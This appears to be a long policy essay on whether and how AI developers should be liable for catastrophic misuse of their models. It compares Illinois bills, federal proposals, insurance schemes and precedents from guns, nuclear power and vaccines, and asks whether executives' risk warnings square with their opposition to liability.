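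Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large chatbot companies to plan for and report the risk of their models causing children serious distress or injury. The attorney general could have sued for penalties of up to $50,000 per violation for chatbot companies and $1 million for large frontier developers. Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable for such harm to children, but its text does not do that, and victims would have had to rely on existing law.

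SB 3261 would nevertheless have done much more than SB 3444 to prevent a catastrophe. It would have barred large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and required their safety plans to be good enough to prevent such a risk if carried out. Anthropic had been wary of similar state powers in 2024, when it asked California to leave the content of safety plans mostly to companies. It may have become more willing to accept them by the time it supported SB 3261, or it may have considered the bill worth supporting despite them.

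In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* first published the testimony, and Miller (2026) had quoted it by 15 May in *It's just a bill*, a post on an Illinois political site. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and could help align state rules with future national standards. She said the company had been "silent" on the safe harbour and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

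Part of this explanation is believable. OpenAI had asked California nine months earlier to recognise federal and international frameworks, and SB 3444 did so in unusual detail. A company that mainly wanted consistent rules would have liked those provisions.

But the safe harbour was so central to the bill that OpenAI could not easily have overlooked it. The bill does not require developers to publish a protocol or a report. It lists what those documents must contain "in order to satisfy" the conditions for immunity, and a developer that ignored them would not get immunity. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. The company had also asked the federal government for liability protections the year before, and according to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had called the bill OpenAI's initiative.

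Public criticism probably contributed to the change. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". Transformer's Shakeel Hashim suggests that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes more, or that Lehane might have been "reading the room". An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right is an iterative process. The bill may also have been an opening position that OpenAI expected to negotiate down.

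Niedermeyer's statement is clear about SB 3444 but does not rule out other protections from liability. In the testimony Transformer quotes, she did not withdraw OpenAI's 2025 request to the White House or say whether a careless developer should be liable when a user commits a crime. It is therefore safer to conclude that OpenAI stopped supporting the safe harbour in SB 3444 than that it now opposes all safe harbours.

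### SB 315 became law instead

In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Transformer describes SB 315 as the successor to SB 3261. Legislators filed SB 315 in January 2025 and later replaced its whole text with the new AI legislation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly finished its work on the bill on 29 May. SB 3444 missed a deadline on 22 May and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It does not appear to have moved since.

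Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework from January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California's SB 53 normally allows. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

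Legislators removed some of the strongest parts of SB 3261. The new law does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it does not require the developer's plan to be good enough to prevent such a risk. A developer can comply by following a weak plan, although the auditor's published report might make the weakness embarrassing.

SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue over violations. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators added this provision by amendment. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, also denies individuals this right, while California's SB 53 does not deny it as explicitly, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

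This is very different from the immunity in SB 3444. A separate provision of SB 315 preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, so the victims of the chemical weapon could still sue for negligence. They could not sue merely because the developer missed an audit, but they might use the missed audit as evidence of carelessness. The developer would probably object that this lets victims enforce SB 315 indirectly, and Illinois courts would have to decide.

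By supporting SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted audits and penalties but no new liability to victims. A $3 million penalty is only 1 percent of the $300 million at stake in the example. Most of a careless developer's financial exposure would still come from ordinary tort law, which SB 315 leaves unchanged and SB 3444 would have blocked.

### Other designs for a shield

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower than SB 3444. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, tell professionals about its known limits and keep this information up to date. It would lose protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill does not appear to have become law.

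Suppose a developer warns doctors that its model is unreliable at choosing doses for children. A doctor relies on it anyway, and a child suffers $2 million of harm. The RISE Act would block the family's suit against the developer, but they could still sue the doctor, who had the training to catch the mistake and probably has malpractice insurance. The bill would not protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist, who has no licence, client or insurer. The argument for moving responsibility to the user is much better when the user is a professional than when the user is a criminal with no money.

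California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Participation would have been voluntary. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, thought other states might copy it and create a policy that was "national, even if it's not federal", according to the California Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme for similar bodies in May 2026, Transformer reports. SB 813 does not appear to have become law.

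Dean Ball has proposed protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to join.

Private certifiers might compete for customers by lowering their standards, since developers would prefer the easiest one. Ball responds that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. A large developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. This might work if the government were willing to act, but officials might hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so could expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

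| Proposal | What the developer must do | Claims it would block | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and report, or use an alternative route | All liability for critical harm | Intentional or reckless harm |
| RISE Act | Publish technical documents and warn professionals of known limits | Suits over professionals' use of AI for clients | Recklessness and fraud |
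| Ball's plan | Obtain certification and pass yearly audits | Tort suits over customers' misuse | Recklessness and gross negligence |
| White House framework | Nothing | State penalties, and perhaps damages, for other people's unlawful conduct | None specific to the clause |

In the chemical weapon case, Ball's plan could lead to a different result from SB 3444. If the certifier had required developers to test filters in several languages, this developer might have fixed the problem before release, or lost its certification for skipping the test. If the certifier had never thought of the problem, the developer would probably be protected, and the victims would again receive nothing from the developer. The quality of the standards therefore matters more than whether a private body wrote them.

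Ball has suggested that a federal standard shielding developers from most liability would be the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to agree on. In the same article, he predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and even Meta could work out a joint position on federal rules. Their split over SB 3444 suggests that agreeing on the conditions would be difficult. Anthropic objected in its statement to immunity from "all liability", so it might accept a bargain that offered narrower protection, but its objection doesn't show that it wants one.

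### The White House clause

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Unlike SB 3444, this clause sets no conditions for developers to meet and no minimum level of harm, so it could cover a single stalking case as well as a biological attack.

Its effect would depend largely on what "penalising" means. If the word covers only fines and other punishment, a state attorney general could not seek civil penalties over the chemical weapon, but the victims could still sue for compensation. If it also covers damages in state courts, the victims would lose their negligence claim, possibly even if the developer had been reckless. Federal law has no general negligence claim to replace it. The framework would let states keep enforcing their general laws, such as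 those on fraud and consumer protection, and a victim could argue that negligence is a general law too. Congress would need to settle this in the text of any bill.

The clause could also lead to disputes about whose conduct a state was penalising. Illinois might fine a developer for skipping the audit that SB 315 requires, which is the developer's own violation, even if the state discovered it only after a user's attack. A negligence claim by victims of a user's crime raises the same problem, because they accuse the developer of its own carelessness. A narrow reading of the clause would allow both kinds of case. But the clause would then have little effect, since states rarely punish a company for another person's crime when the company did nothing wrong.

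The clause is similar in substance to what Google had told the White House it wanted a year earlier, and it fits a16z's slogan about regulating harms instead of model development. This does not prove that either company persuaded the administration to include it. The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, which it does not appear to have done.

### Is a safe harbour a good bargain?

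Supporters of a safe harbour can reasonably argue that developers don't know what a jury will consider careless, and that a list of required precautions would tell them in advance. A legislature could also offer protection in exchange for things that are hard to impose by law, such as access for outside testers. Some developers might do more for safety under a safe harbour than under negligence law. If a company expects that victims will rarely be able to prove the harm wouldn't have happened without its model, it may not spend much on safety to avoid lawsuits, but it could spend more to qualify for protection that is valuable enough.

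SB 3444 would have given developers less certainty than it seemed to. After a catastrophe, victims would have accused the developer of recklessness, and the parties would have argued about whether the model materially enabled the harm and how many injuries were serious. If the developer had published a report with tests showing that the model could help novices make weapons, then released it with weak safeguards, victims might have used the report as evidence that it knew the danger. That would have given developers a reason to write vague reports, which would have defeated much of the purpose of requiring them.

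A safe harbour also weakens the incentive to do anything beyond its conditions. Suppose the required precautions cost $5 million a year, and another $2 million of testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, a developer has a reason to pay for the extra testing because a jury might find it careless not to. With a complete shield, it has no legal reason to do so, though it might still want to protect its reputation or prevent the harm. Legislators could add the testing to the required precautions once they learned about it, but AI methods change faster than most statutes.

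A law could give developers partial protection by letting them use certification as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. In the chemical weapon case, the victims could still win by showing that the developer's competitors tested filters in other languages. Developers would have less certainty than under immunity, but they would still have a reason to fix problems the certifier missed.

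A legislature could also compensate victims in some other way. When Congress restricted suits against vaccine makers in 1986, it created a fund for injured people and paid for it with a tax on vaccines. SB 3444 would have taken away victims' claims without creating a fund or requiring insurance. According to Schweikert, Ramakrishnan told the Illinois senators that tort suits are not enough by themselves but are "an essential basis" for further laws. A legislature that removes that basis should be able to show what it gets in return. Under SB 3444, it would have received documents that most of the leading developers were already publishing.

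Outside audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 would make a future safe harbour somewhat easier to justify, because a developer could no longer qualify just by declaring that it had followed its own framework. But the auditors check whether a company complies with the law and its framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass every audit with a framework that tests its filters only in English.

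## Would liability make catastrophic misuse less likely?

Liability would probably make developers more careful about misuse, but its effect weakens once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer facing a $40 million judgment over a hospital attack has a good financial reason to fix a known jailbreak. It may have little extra reason to prevent an attack costing $1 trillion, because it would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone. Several scholars have proposed solutions, and the history of guns, nuclear power and vaccines provides some evidence of how well they might work.

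### How damages encourage care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, such as keeping someone on the barge, with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A developer should therefore fix a jailbreak if the fix costs $200,000 and would prevent $5 million in expected harm, but could reasonably leave it alone if the fix would prevent only $50,000 in expected harm.

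In theory, a company that can pay damages takes the same precautions under negligence as under strict liability. Under negligence, it takes every precaution the formula requires, because it then owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm, so it takes any precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid. But because the company also pays for harm that those precautions don't prevent, strict liability gives it a reason to release fewer models or release them later. That is useful if a model is dangerous even when its developer is careful, but it may do more harm than good if the public receives most of the model's benefits. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of those benefits.

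Real courts are less exact than the formula. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that they mostly compare a company with its industry's best practice. A developer then has a reason to keep up with its competitors, but less reason to do better than they do. (Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, although his employer did not fund the article.)

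Liability could even make developers less informed about risks, because victims can use a company's own test results against it. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society now depends heavily on them to do. He therefore calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulators or neutral experts to check that companies look for dangers.

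### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

The economist Steven Shavell described the **judgment-proof problem** in 1986. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) summarizes it, parties that cannot fully pay for the damage they cause will disregard any liability beyond their assets. The hospital attacker with $15,000 is an obvious example, but a large company can also be judgment-proof if the damage exceeds its assets.

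Suppose a catastrophe involving a developer's model would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $500 million a year in expected harm. A company that skipped the precaution would be negligent under the Hand formula.

But a company with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than $20 billion. Under strict liability, its expected payments are $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $50 million to save $10 million. A company that could pay the full $1 trillion would save $500 million, so it would take the precaution. The precaution saves a company more than it costs only if the company has more than $100 billion in assets.

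A negligence rule works slightly better here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. By taking care, the $20 billion company would save its whole expected liability of $20 million, which is still less than the care would cost. The company value at which it would break even falls to $50 billion.

| What the company can pay | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it spend $50 million? |
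|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| $80 billion | $40 million | $80 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

These figures hold only if victims would always win a justified claim. If victims could prove in only half of cases that the attacker needed the model, every saving would halve and the break-even points would double.

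Companies do seem to respond to limits on their liability. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied what happened after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry a form of insurance, which made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, and environmental outcomes improved sharply.

Trout tested whether leading AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he considers about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic could might have depended on whether investors gave them more money or abandoned them. He concluded, to his surprise, that developers' inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem.

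His conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which is only 2% of the damage in the example. Some of his valuations soon became outdated. He put Anthropic at about $60 billion, but investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025. Even so, a higher valuation doesn't guarantee that victims could collect more, because a catastrophe large enough to create a huge liability would probably also destroy much of the company's market value.

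Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions more than limited assets do. Work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and rivals can copy the results. Some executives also believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape humanity's future. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. If he is right, the threat of having to pay damages may not influence them much either.

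However, bankruptcy would cost the owners their future profits as well as their present assets. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company may take more care than the Hand formula requires if it mainly fears ruin from an accident, but takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict if it mainly fears losing to competitors. Trout suspects that many AI startups mainly fear losing to competitors.

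### Charging developers for smaller warnings

Gabriel Weil, who helped write the Rhode Island and New York bills, wants to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases linked to a much larger danger. The developer would pay victims ordinary compensation, plus an additional sum for the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

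Suppose a model helps an amateur make a toxin that injures 20 people, causing $10 million in losses, and that such an incident has a 5% chance of happening each year. Suppose also that the $50 million precaution would halve both the chance of such an incident and the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. If courts imposed $20 billion in punitive damages for each incident, the developer's expected payments would be $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The precaution would cut those expected payments by about $500 million a year, so even the $20 billion company would take it.

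The proposal depends on smaller incidents being fairly common. If they had only a 0.2% chance of happening each year, halving that chance would save the same company about $20 million, and the company would decline again. Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if developers expected such "warning shots" to be rare. Misuse can also provide an excellent warning without leaving an injured victim to sue, for example if the police arrest someone before they use a weapon a model helped them build.

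Developers might also prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A filter that catches clumsy requests would stop most amateurs, but an experienced group might still get help with something much worse. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how much the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction, and experts disagree greatly about the size of the risk.

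The legal obstacles are serious. Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the toxin example, the ratio would be 2,000 to 1.

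In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout argued that such awards would send developers a very unclear signal, and that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. He proposed that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. In the example, accurate fees would come to $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the precaution, so any developer able to pay the fees would take the precaution.

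Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts and developers, rewarding them through a method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so he suggests ignoring each company's own answers when setting its fee. If the experts mistakenly put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the precaution would reduce the fees by only $50 million, exactly what it costs, and so would save nothing overall.

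Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, still considers liability the best main tool, because it directly addresses the problem of companies imposing risks on other people. Van der Merwe and his co-authors prefer regulation. The numbers above support their view for the largest catastrophes, unless a legislature adopts something like Weil's or Trout's repairs.

### Compulsory insurance

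A simpler fix is to require developers to buy insurance. They would pay a premium for the risk every year, and a careful company might pay less. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) combines this requirement with liability rules from the nuclear industry. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and it would be exclusive, so victims could not sue a deployer instead. This proposal is nearly the opposite of Google's position on misuse.

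Trout wants a limit on liability because he thinks premiums would otherwise be unaffordable. He also argues that a limit far above $200 billion would lead companies to do less AI work, but not to do it more carefully. The example suggests that a higher limit could make them more careful. A company liable for up to $200 billion would take the $50 million precaution because doing so would save it $100 million a year. If the precaution cost $300 million, the company would refuse, even though it would still prevent $500 million in expected harm.

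The supply of insurance is a tighter constraint. If the $20 billion company bought another $20 billion in cover, the precaution would save the company and its insurer only $20 million a year between them. They would need $80 billion in cover to break even, four times the most that Trout thinks the market could provide.

Insurers can also inspect a company, require safeguards or refuse to cover it. Trout's 2025 article examines when they do this well enough to outweigh **moral hazard**, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay. He finds that insurers put the most effort into this when a few large customers face rare and very expensive losses. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, as do mutuals, which their customers own. An insurer with no competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can copy the results.

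The studies he cites mostly fit this pattern. Insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents, but insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. Insurers are also better at pricing dangers they have thought about. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, survived COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered business closures had not expected long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses.

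Trout would therefore require only a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. He would encourage them to form a mutual, and the government could force insurers to offer joint cover if they failed to. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout a year for a few hundred million dollars in cover, but would probably not offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, $300 million in cover would cost $30 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

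Misuse is harder to insure than accidents because attackers may adapt to each new safeguard, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Insurance can also attract criminals, since kidnappers may demand more from an insured victim. In principle, a company can still insure against its own carelessness in letting someone else commit a crime, though not against a crime it commits deliberately.

Insurers also have a reason to reduce their customers' liability without making anyone safer. Research that Trout cites found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped customers hide damaging information about attacks. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might resist better safety standards, because each improvement by one customer would make the others look negligent. Insurers would gain less from these tactics under strict liability.

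Insurers have not yet taken on much catastrophic AI risk. According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as invented answers and copyright violations. But insurers had begun adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Other insurers saw a business opportunity, and Tran reports that several large ones were testing policies for losses from chatbot errors.

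Trout thinks almost all existing insurance policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to many of the worst misuse scenarios. Coverage limits are also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be 0.03% of the damage in the example.

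### Guns

Firearms are the closest match to AI misuse because strangers to the manufacturer do most of the harm. In the late 1990s, American cities began suing gun manufacturers over the cost of shootings. Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government in 2000 to add locks and impose rules on its dealers, partly to escape these suits. Gun owners boycotted the company, and it never carried out much of the agreement. The episode suggests that lawsuits can push a manufacturer towards precautions, but that pressure from customers can outweigh the threat of lawsuits.

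Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which blocks most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over other people's crimes. It has several exceptions, including one for defective designs. But that exception doesn't help if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, because a court must then treat the crime as the only legal cause of the injury. A similar rule for AI would end the hospital patients' case, even if the developer had known about the jailbreak for months.

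Another exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on how they sell or market guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used it to sue Remington, which had made the killer's rifle, over its advertising. Insurance can compensate victims when a manufacturer can't. Remington had already gone bankrupt when its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay the families $73 million.

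In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico tried to use the same exception. It accused gun companies of helping dealers who illegally sold weapons to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico because its complaint did not plausibly show that the companies had taken part in the dealers' crimes. Mexico had mainly accused them of failing to stop sales they knew some dealers were making. The court relied on *Taamneh*, the case about ISIS and Twitter, so the ruling makes it harder to sue an AI developer for aiding and abetting a user. It does not block ordinary negligence claims against AI developers, whom no equivalent federal law protects.

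It is hard to tell whether the 2005 law led to more shootings, because it applied to the whole country at once and many states already had similar protections. But the gun industry is an example of a liability shield with very little to replace the lawsuits it blocks. Congress has kept guns outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority, so the agency can't order a manufacturer to fix a dangerous design. Gun manufacturers also did not have to accept anything like the certification and audits in Dean Ball's plan for AI.

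Gun manufacturers lose control of their guns once they sell them, so the comparison with AI developers suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Shootings are also frequent, and most harm few people, so the gun industry provides little evidence about trillion-dollar catastrophes.

### Nuclear power

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear companies would owe for an accident. Private insurers initially covered $60 million per plant, and the government added $500 million. Today each site has $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all U.S. commercial reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

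In return for the limit, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that the operator was careless. This is a much better deal for them than SB 3444, which required no insurance. Operators also need a licence and face regular government inspections.

The government's early fees did little for safety. Trout explains that the government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so an operator could not pay less by being more careful. Shared liability probably worked better, because it gives each company a reason to worry about the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares advice. When one company's chief executive ignored warnings, the institute took them to the board and the regulator, which helped force him out.

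Japanese law set no limit on what TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, could owe for damage from an accident, but it required the company to have only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) in insurance or other security. By 2016 the government put the total cost of the 2011 disaster, including the clean-up, at ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $200 billion. TEPCO could not pay, so the government provided money and took control of the company. Unlimited liability had not solved the judgment-proof problem. If AI developers expect a similar rescue, they have even less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

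The American system would be easiest to copy for a small number of frontier developers with hosted models. If six of them each promised to pay $3 billion after a catastrophe, each would want the others to be careful. Victims could collect $18 billion, but that is under 2% of the damage in the example. The comparison is also weaker for open-weight models, which may have thousands of copies, while a reactor sits on one fenced site. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that nuclear law offers a precedent for holding companies liable when they fail to provide adequate security, which is the most useful part of the comparison for misuse.

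### Vaccines

The American vaccine programme is better at compensating people than at encouraging care. Since 1988, people who believe a routine vaccine injured them have generally had to apply to a federal fund before they can sue. Congress finances the fund with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine costs an extra $2.25. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and up to $250,000 for a death. It has paid more than $5 billion.

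Injured people can reject the fund's decision and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot claim a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to be careful, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a vaccine before they can sell it and can withdraw its approval later.

An AI fund could pay victims quickly and would not require them to prove that a developer was careless. If developers paid $1 a year for each of a billion users, the fund would collect enough to cover the expected harm in the example, $1 billion a year. But a developer would pay the same whether its safeguards were good or bad. Trout considers flat-tax funds the worst form of insurance for encouraging care, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. In the United States, most AI developers can release a model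 without a regulator's approval.

The reasons for protecting the two industries also differ. Vaccines protect even people who never receive them, and Congress feared that manufacturers would stop making them. Tran questions whether the public should cover the risks of private AI companies whose products do not clearly provide similar benefits. Vaccine injuries are also side effects of normal use, so the programme is little help in working out how to deter a company from accidentally helping criminals.

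### Does liability slow useful innovation?

Liability can make catastrophic misuse less likely, and it sometimes encourages innovation too. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited damages against doctors and hospitals. Patents for medical devices fell by about 14% on average, probably because doctors who faced less liability had less reason to buy safer equipment. Making AI deployers liable might similarly increase demand for models that resist misuse.

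Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant manufacturers, and patents for implants fell by about 36% compared with other medical devices. Congress gave suppliers more protection in 1998.

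Like DuPont, AI developers supply a general-purpose technology to other companies. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it could avoid the lawsuits by giving up very little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models and would be much less likely to withdraw them. The example better supports the argument when it comes from a company that gives away an open-weight model and earns little from the people who use it.

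Trout cites a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which found that moderate liability costs tended to increase companies' research spending, while very high costs reduced it. All of these studies concern industries with regular injuries and many years of claims. None measures how companies respond to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, so they are better evidence about the cost of liability for ordinary misuse than about whether liability would prevent the worst attacks.

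## Can a company reject liability and still believe its models could cause a catastrophe?

A company can consistently fear that its models could cause a catastrophe and oppose liability for it, because what a model might do is a separate question from who should pay for the damage. The company may still be treating the public unfairly or hiding its real reasons. But its opposition is poor evidence that its executives secretly doubt their own warnings, since opposition to liability comes from people who believe in the danger as well as people who dismiss it.

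### The charge

The accusation is strongest as a dilemma. A company's leaders warn that AI could cause a catastrophe but keep building it, and they object when a legislator proposes making the company pay if its model contributes to one. Either they believe their warnings and want strangers to bear a risk they consider serious, or they don't believe them and have misled the public.

Two former OpenAI employees made a similar argument on 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI wrote to oppose SB 1047. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) reminded California's leaders that Sam Altman had described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. A month later,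 Saunders (2024) told the Senate that he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own.

Altman's record supports their case. In May 2023 he proposed that a federal agency license the most powerful models. SB 1047 required no licence. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Kelsey Piper of Vox in July 2024 that some chief executives favoured licensing but that he had rejected it as too strict. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it was milder in this respect than Altman's proposal.

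The letter is mainly about regulation, however, and does not show that OpenAI rejected all liability for catastrophes.

In the same interview, Wiener accused opponents of a different inconsistency. He said some of them dismissed catastrophic risk as "science fiction" and then protested, "We can't possibly be liable if these catastrophes happen." Saunders and Kokotajlo, by contrast, were criticising a company whose leader had warned of the danger.

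Wiener's point is sound for catastrophe liability, which should cost a developer almost nothing if catastrophes never happen. But SB 1047 would also have required safety plans and yearly audits, which even a sceptic would have had to pay for. Wiener was also describing many opponents at once, so the people who called the danger science fiction may not have been the ones who worried about liability.

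### What leaders have said about the danger

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Later that month he, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Some leaders have estimated the risk. Amodei put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25% in October 2023, and the chance of things going very badly at 25% in September 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. Hassabis declined to give a number in July 2025 but said the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

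Meta's leaders have been less worried. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears that AI would threaten humanity "complete B.S." in October 2024. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

Nearly all of these remarks are about AI in general, and someone could believe them all and still think their own company's models were safe. Statements about particular models are better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, though it had no definite proof of danger. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei used his own company's Claude Mythos Preview as the main example of "very real risks to cybersecurity",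 including disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were planning how to handle the backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Top executives reportedly "believe a major incident is inevitable". Axios did not name its sources, so this second-hand evidence of executives' private views is weaker than the published statements.

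### Is it a contradiction?

The two positions contradict each other only with a further premise, such as "anyone who knowingly creates a serious risk should pay if the harm occurs". Many people accept that principle, but a company can reject it. A surgeon, for example, might tell a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of death and still think she should not have to pay if the patient dies despite careful surgery.

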